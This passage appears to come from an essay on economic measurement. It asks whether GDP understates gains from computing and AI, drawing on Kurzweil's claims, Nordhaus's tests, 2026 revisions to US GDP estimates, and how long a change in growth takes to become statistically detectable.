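Kurzweil argues that the growth is missing because GDP leaves most of it out. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the $3.1 million computer he used as a student, but it adds only its price, a few hundred dollars, to GDP. Many online services are free. He cites an estimate that social media brought in $36 billion a year in American advertising but was worth over $1 trillion to its users, based on the time they spent on it.

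Even this generous figure is too small to support his forecast. A trillion dollars was about 5% of the US economy at the time. Spread over 15 years, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, far too little to bring growth up to 3.5%. FAI suggests a simpler explanation for much of the gap, which is that each further improvement in computing power is worth less to the people who buy it.

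Nordhaus's sixth test helps show how large the errors could be. If official figures miss improvements in the computers that a hospital or factory buys, it will seem to produce more from the same inputs, and the gain will appear as productivity growth in its industry. Nordhaus found no broad increase of this kind up to 2014. The test doesn't cover improvements in products consumers use directly, such as phones, where he agrees that official figures understate growth.

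AI makes some of these errors larger because prices in its industries are hard to measure. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4% (*GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The estimate later rose by almost a percentage point, to 4.3%, largely because of new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). If software was cheaper than statisticians thought, the same spending counts as more software.

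Some gains from AI could also lower measured output. FAI cites research suggesting that better video games led young men to work less. Very entertaining AI might similarly make people happier while reducing how much they produce for sale. Brynjolfsson's J-curve has a related cause. Statisticians count staff time spent on reorganising as a cost, even if it will increase output later.

These problems matter most for small changes. If annual growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points around its average, a lasting rise from 2% to 3% would take about nine years to distinguish from chance with reasonable confidence, and a price revision could hide it for longer. A rise from 2% to 10% would be evident in the first year.
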